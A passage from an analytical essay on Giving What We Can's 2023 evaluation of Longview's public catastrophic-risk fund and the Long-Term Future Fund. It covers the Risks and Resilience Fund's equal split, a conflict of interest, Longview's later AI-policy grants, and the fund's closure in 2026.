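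This finding is damaging for a fund that had presented legibility as its main attraction, because a donor who reads only the arguments in favour cannot tell a grant that Longview was sure about from one it nearly turned down. The omission was also unfair to Longview, whose reasoning was more balanced than the reports made it look. GWWC did not lack material, since Longview had already written down the arguments against. Some of these may have been too sensitive to publish, as a recipient would not welcome a public list of its weaknesses, but Townsend did not offer this as an excuse. He recommended that Longview treat the reasoning more even-handedly in its own reports.

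A reader on the forum similarly asked whether Longview could publish more without much extra work if its process was already so solid. The evaluation was also somewhat opaque, because GWWC could not share the details of individual grants. Townsend acknowledged that readers would still have to trust GWWC's judgement to a significant extent.

### The comparison with the LTFF

The LTFF made more grants related to AI, and its grants were generally smaller. Its grants around that time included $6,000 for a month-long literature review and $62,150 for research on debate, a technique for supervising AI systems. Every recipient in the August 2023 report of Longview's fund got at least $52,000. Longview made fewer and larger grants, so it could spend longer on each.

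Giving What We Can (GWWC) thought that the LTFF had more room to improve its processes. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* recommended that the LTFF record more and better reasoning for its grants and answer applicants faster. GWWC attributed both problems to difficulty keeping up with a surge in applications. The LTFF's outgoing chair had described the same strain in August 2023, in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. The fund had gone from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023, and some applicants had waited a very long time for an answer. However, the chair had no particular reason to think that the quality of the grants had declined, and GWWC was careful not to infer from Longview's better process that Longview made more cost-effective grants.

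Donations to the LTFF had more counterfactual effect, because donations to Longview's fund were more likely to displace money from Open Philanthropy or Longview's major donors.

Whether the LTFF was the better choice depends on what happens to the displaced money. Suppose that 70 cents of every dollar given to Longview's fund frees foundation money for other projects, while only 20 cents of a dollar given to the LTFF does. Let E be the good that a dollar does at the recipients of Longview's fund, L the good it does at the LTFF's, and F the good it does at whatever the foundations support next. A dollar to Longview's fund then does 0.3E + 0.7F of good, and a dollar to the LTFF does 0.8L + 0.2F. Longview's fund does more good if 0.3E + 0.5F is greater than 0.8L, which can happen despite its much higher displacement if the foundations spend their freed money well enough.

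These percentages are invented, and GWWC had no good estimates of the real ones or of E, F and L. Experts in catastrophic risk often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm, much of the work is new, and there is no agreed measure of success. GWWC concluded that it had no justifiable reason to prefer either fund for a donor's next dollar.

Speaking for himself, though, Townsend withdrew his concession to Sempere about the LTFF's smaller grants, without explaining what had changed his mind. Read literally, the withdrawal is a surprisingly strong claim, because the LTFF had made hundreds of grants and some could easily have beaten another fund's average. He may only have meant that he no longer expected small grants to be better as a class, which would fit GWWC's refusal to rank the funds.

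### The equal split

GWWC recommended both funds. In November 2023 it created the Risks and Resilience Fund for donors who did not know how to choose among its recommendations, and divided the money equally between the two. Longview and the LTFF had each shown that they could grant millions of dollars a year, so GWWC did not expect its contributions to push either of them into funding much weaker projects. GWWC had no reason to favour one fund, so an equal split was an obvious default. It also spared GWWC from backing or rejecting a fund it had created itself.

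Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* lists the transfers. In the first round, early in 2024, GWWC divided $111,248 and £15,807. Payments to the LTFF fell behind in 2025, while EA Funds was merging with the Centre for Effective Altruism, but in December GWWC sent the LTFF $376,775, the same amount Longview had received in dollars since July.

By June 2026, Longview's half had reached roughly $1 million across three currencies, which is a lot for a fund that had granted a little over $3.5 million in total. Some of these donors might have given to Longview's fund anyway, but the evaluation clearly affected where a substantial amount of money went.

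The arrangement is ending because both funds are closing. Giving What We Can said in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that it would still divide donations received before October 2026 between the two funds and allocate later ones according to new evaluations.

### The conflict of interest and the handover

GWWC had started the fund, chosen Longview to run it and written its reports. Townsend, who led the evaluation, had also co-written the launch post. GWWC and Longview were projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. GWWC regards some conflicts of interest as nearly unavoidable in a small field, but this one was unusually close.

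Partway through the evaluation, GWWC decided to stop handling the fund's communications, and Longview agreed to take full ownership. The Longtermism Fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund, and GWWC wrote to all previous donors on 28 November. Townsend stressed that the transfer did not materially change the fund's grantmaking. The main difference was that Longview would now publish its own grant reports.

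Giving What We Can later explained that it had stepped down so that it could decide more impartially whether to recommend the fund. The handover helped, because GWWC would no longer write publicity for a fund it was recommending and could criticise future reports without criticising itself. The handover did not resolve the separate issue of the shared legal entity. According to the accounts of EV UK (2023), the British arm of Effective Ventures, its trustees decided that same month to turn all its projects into independent organisations, but they expected this to take one to two years.

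The handover did not make the evaluation independent, because the same people finished it and a harsh verdict would still have reflected badly on GWWC's decisions to start the fund and to choose Longview. GWWC was also arranging for Longview to take over the fund while it was assessing Longview's work. Because the fund's future was uncertain, GWWC did not know at first whether it was evaluating all of Longview's work, its grantmaking or only this fund. GWWC was slow to clarify this even after Longview had agreed to the transfer, which Townsend called a mistake.

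One reason for the recommendation was also partly circular. GWWC praised the fund's scope and structure for matching the aims of the Risks and Resilience Fund, which was meant as a default choice for a wide range of donors. But GWWC had pushed for the creation of Longview's fund with very similar aims in mind, so a close match was likely. Townsend acknowledged this history and still counted the match in the fund's favour. The match shows that the fund suited GWWC's purpose, but it is little evidence of whether the grants did much good.

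There is no clear sign that the conflict distorted the result. GWWC criticised its own reports bluntly, and it gave the LTFF an equal share even though it found more to fix there. Its doubts about the LTFF's processes also match what the LTFF's chair had written. However, the findings in Longview's favour rest mostly on private files, so donors could not check whether GWWC had been too lenient.

A second evaluation could have tested the first one after Longview had run the fund alone for a while. *GWWC’s 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) named Longview's fund and the LTFF among the next priorities for Giving What We Can, which had last examined them in 2023. Both funds announced their closure before Giving What We Can evaluated them again.

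## Longview's reports and the closure of the fund

After the handover, Longview Philanthropy wrote the fund's reports itself. It published one in December 2023, then annual reports for 2024 and 2025. The fund grew in those years and put most of its money into AI policy. Longview then decided that a public fund was not the best use of its time.

### The last grants of 2023

Longview's list of 2023 grants includes three that Giving What We Can (GWWC) never reported: $100,000 to the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, $50,000 to Blueprint Biosecurity, and $20,000 to Brown University and the Oregon Research Institute. These grants probably date from the last months of the year, because GWWC's August report does not include them and an older version of the fund's web page, copied by the grant search site Granted AI, lists a separate report for December 2023. In May 2024, the "full list" of the fund's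 grants on GWWC's donation site still had only the nine that GWWC had reported.

Longview Philanthropy later summarized the result of each grant in one line. FAR.AI "found vulnerabilities in superhuman AI", and the Brown and Oregon project "protected nuclear decisions from bias". The second claim can hardly be literally true of a $20,000 grant. The researchers may have found ways to make such decisions less biased, but governments would have to adopt those methods before any decisions were protected.

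Longview Philanthropy explained its support for Blueprint Biosecurity in much more detail in a separate write-up. Far-UVC is a type of ultraviolet light that disables germs in the air and on surfaces and appears to be safe for people. Blueprint Biosecurity planned to commission outside scientists to test its safety. The evidence on skin was already good, because the outermost skin cells absorb most of the light and have no nucleus, and so no DNA to damage. Less was known about eyes, for which the American workplace limit is about a third of the limit for skin. Far-UVC also produces a little ozone, which reacts with chemicals such as the lemon scent in cleaning products to form fine particles that can harm the lungs. The results also matter for how many germs the lamps can kill, because the legal limit determines how bright the lamps can be.

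Longview also reported doubts, mainly about whether far-UVC would do much to slow the worst pandemics. The lamps were too expensive for a significant share of indoor spaces, and running them brightly enough might prove impractical. The experiments could show how much light is safe but would not make the lamps cheaper.

This is close to what the 2023 evaluation called for, because a donor could read the write-up and reasonably disagree with the grant. However, Longview expressed no doubts about Blueprint Biosecurity as an organisation and did not discuss whether someone else would have funded the work. It also left out the grant's amount and the fund's name, so donors had to work out for themselves that the write-up was about their money.

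### Six European groups and the Code of Practice

In 2024 the fund granted $1,293,000, of which $733,000 (57%) went to six civil society organisations invited to help draft the Code of Practice for the European Union's AI Act. The code explains how companies that make general-purpose AI models can comply with the Act. These details matter because, even when a law requires companies to assess serious risks, someone has to decide which risks count and how thorough the assessment must be.

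Longview gave three reasons why these grants suited the fund. Expert advice to the people implementing the Act was vitally important and easy for donors to understand. The groups needed money from varied sources to remain credibly independent of any single interest group. The need was urgent, and the fund could pay quickly.

The grants do well on legibility, the first of the fund's original criteria. A newcomer can see that AI companies can afford to have staff comment on every draft, that small nonprofits often cannot, and that a grant would help reduce this imbalance. It is much harder to tell whether the money changed the code. The groups had already been invited, so the effect of the grants was whatever the groups contributed beyond what they would have managed without the money. Longview called the grants "emergency support", which suggests that it expected this difference to be large.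 But Longview did not name the six groups or say how much each received when it announced the grants, so readers of the announcement could follow the general argument but could not check it for any one group.

The argument from independence fits the original criteria best. If a company dislikes a proposed rule and dismisses the fund-supported group behind it as the mouthpiece of one billionaire, the group can reply that its grant came from many ordinary people, none of whom could pressure it by threatening to stop giving.

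That reply is only partly convincing, because the donors left the choice of all six groups to Longview, which depends on wealthy donors for its own running costs. The company could complain that one adviser with firm views on AI risk had funded six of the groups involved in the drafting. A pooled fund protects a group against pressure from any single donor, but the group still needs the grantmaker's approval to get another grant. How much this matters depends on the share of each group's budget that came from the fund.

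Speed was not one of the original criteria, and under GWWC the fund made grants only about every six months and sometimes paid them late. Longview's usual process also takes time. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* explains that staff investigate a project in two stages and write a report for a philanthropist, who then has to approve the grant. The public fund's donors had already given their money, so Longview could skip this approval.

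Any fund that already holds money has this advantage, though, even if all of it came from a few large donors. In December 2024, Longview's Frontier AI Fund began operating as a private fund for large donors that can also pay for urgent projects. Longview then no longer needed small donors to act quickly on AI, and independence was the best remaining reason to pay for such work from a public fund.

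Longview wanted the European grants to illustrate the fund's strategy. They suited a fund with many small donors better than most of the nine early grants, which Longview had justified mainly by citing the recipients' plans and track records.

### More AI and a looser test

The other $560,000 in 2024 went to four organisations:

- The Council on Strategic Risks received $210,000 to promote non-nuclear deterrence, 14 times its first grant from the fund.
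- The Horizon Institute for Public Service received $150,000 to place people with technical expertise in government.
- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $150,000 to advise on biosecurity and AI policy.
- Pacific Forum received $50,000 to convene Track II dialogues between the United States and China, which are unofficial talks, usually among experts and former officials.

Biosecurity received 31% of the money in 2023. In 2024, Longview mentioned biosecurity in describing only one grant, which also funded AI policy.

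The trend continued in 2025. Longview Philanthropy (2025), in *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF*, reported raising $1.5 million from 2,171 donors and making six grants. It described the grants by type without naming the recipients. The policy grants concerned the regulation of advanced AI in the United States and Europe, and included talks between Americans and Chinese on AI and arms control, as well as training for work in government. The research grants were for testing what AI systems can do, including whether they could speed up the misuse of biology, and for studying how rapid progress in AI might affect society. The grants now addressed biological and military risks mainly where these overlapped with AI.

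In 2022 GWWC had promised to spread the money across causes unless one proved persistently and notably more cost-effective than the others. Longview may have concluded that AI met that condition, or that its separate Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was better suited to making nuclear grants. It gave neither explanation when it announced the six grants. By then, donors who had chosen the fund for its mix of causes were supporting something much closer to an AI fund.

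Longview also relaxed its criterion that a project would benefit from diverse funding. In 2025 it wrote that recipients "often, though not always, pass this test", though it still required every recipient to have a compelling, transparent and public case that would appeal to a wide range of donors. This was candid and did not break an earlier promise, since the launch post had joined the two criteria with "and/or". But if a recipient has no particular need for many donors, $100,000 from the public helps it no more than $100,000 from one of Longview's wealthy clients.

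Some of the public's money reached the fund through Giving What We Can (GWWC), which transferred about $422,000, £105,000 and €32,000 from the Risks and Resilience Fund between March and October 2025. If the $1.5 million includes these transfers, they made up roughly 40% of it. This money also came from many individuals, but they had let GWWC decide which funds should get it.

### Outcomes, downsides and private reports

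Longview improved on GWWC's reports by telling donors what had happened to earlier grants. Its announcement of the 2024 report gives a result for each of the eight grants made in 2023 and refers readers to the full report for longer updates. None of the eight results is a failure, or even a clear disappointment. All eight grants may have gone well, but Longview's principles favour risky projects that might succeed spectacularly, and one would expect some of these to fail. Longview did not compare the results in the announcement with its earlier predictions, so donors could not tell which grants had done better or worse than it expected.

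The announcement contains no arguments against any grant. Longview wrote that the full report would cover each new project, how it was meant to reduce risk, and the track record of the organisation running it. Longview did not mention downsides in this description, though a short description might easily omit them. The far-UVC project is the fund's only grant after August 2023 for which Longview clearly set out serious doubts in public.

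Longview promises its major donors much more. For each recommended grant, they get the best case against it, Longview's reasons for going ahead anyway, numerical predictions and a plan for tracking progress. After the grant, staff assess how it has performed against expectations and whether they would make it again. So Longview already had a format for the even-handed reports that the evaluation called for, and would mainly have had to decide how much to make public.

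Longview sends the reports of its private funds directly to donors, and argues that this lets it support confidential or unusually ambitious projects. That argument is reasonable for the sensitive parts of a report. For example, staff can write frankly about the weaknesses of an organisation's director for a handful of donors, but might damage the organisation if they published the same comments. The argument is weaker for doubts like those about far-UVC, which Longview published without any obvious harm to the recipient.

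### Why Longview closed the fund

In 2026 Longview announced that it was closing the fund and would accept no new donations. It said that running a public fund across several causes takes sustained time and attention, whereas its comparative advantage lies in advising major donors. Donations already in progress would count towards a final round of grants if they reached GWWC by 30 September 2026. The fund had by then granted more than $3.5 million, about $2.2 million of it by the end of 2024.

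Longview could instead spend its time on larger private funds such as the Frontier AI Fund. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, the fund raised $20 million in its first nine months, up to September 2025, and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations. It paid out an average of $3.7 million every three months, about as much as the public fund granted in four years. Longview offers the private fund's first report to people considering a gift of more than $100,000. The average donor to the public fund in 2025 gave about $690, so a single gift of $100,000 equals the gifts of about 145 such donors.

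These figures alone do not show that the public fund was a poor use of time, because running it may have taken little time. Longview drew on research it was already doing for its other donors, so finding grants for the fund should have taken little extra work. The extra work was choosing projects that the public would understand, writing reports and dealing with donors. GWWC had done much of this before the handover. Afterwards, more of it fell to Longview, which specialises in wealthy clients. Longview did not link the closure to the handover, but the added work probably made the fund harder to justify.

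Covering several causes may also have become awkward. Going into 2026, Longview had six grantmakers for AI and four for nuclear weapons. The managers it listed for the public fund were its chief executive, two nuclear specialists and one AI specialist. None of them worked mainly on biosecurity.

Longview directed more than $50 million in 2025 and expected to grow further. The public fund's $1.5 million was about 3% of the 2025 total. In November 2025, Longview was still asking the public for donations to spend in 2026, but commenters under its appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed only its private funds. One of them, Zach Stein-Perlman, endorsed the Frontier AI Fund and then debated the merits of another private fund, on digital sentience, with the Longview grantmaker who runs it.

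### Where donors can give now

Longview directed its small donors to GWWC's Risks and Resilience Fund, but said it had not evaluated that fund in depth. This was an odd substitute, because the Risks and Resilience Fund had been splitting its money between Longview's fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, both of which were closing.

Giving What We Can (GWWC) had hoped to find replacements in 2026, but of the eight grantmakers and evaluators it approached, only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready for evaluation. GWWC aimed to have the results by December. If the results are good, it will probably send that fund some of the donations received from October 2026 onwards, but not all, because nuclear policy is only one way to reduce catastrophic risk. It plans to hold the rest until it has evaluated more funds in early 2027, including the Transformative AI Fund, the successor to the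 Long-Term Future Fund. If none of them is good enough, GWWC's researchers expect to choose projects themselves after consulting experts.

Most of the money given in November 2026 may therefore not reach a project until the spring. GWWC thinks a better-informed choice is worth the delay. Donors who disagree can give directly to the Transformative AI Fund, the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund or Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. GWWC lists all three but does not yet recommend them.

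The final round of Longview's public fund was due in late 2026. It was to include money from the Risks and Resilience Fund, which sent about $128,000, £54,000 and €29,000 in the first half of the year. Longview promised a last grant report before the end of 2026, but had not published it by 21 November.
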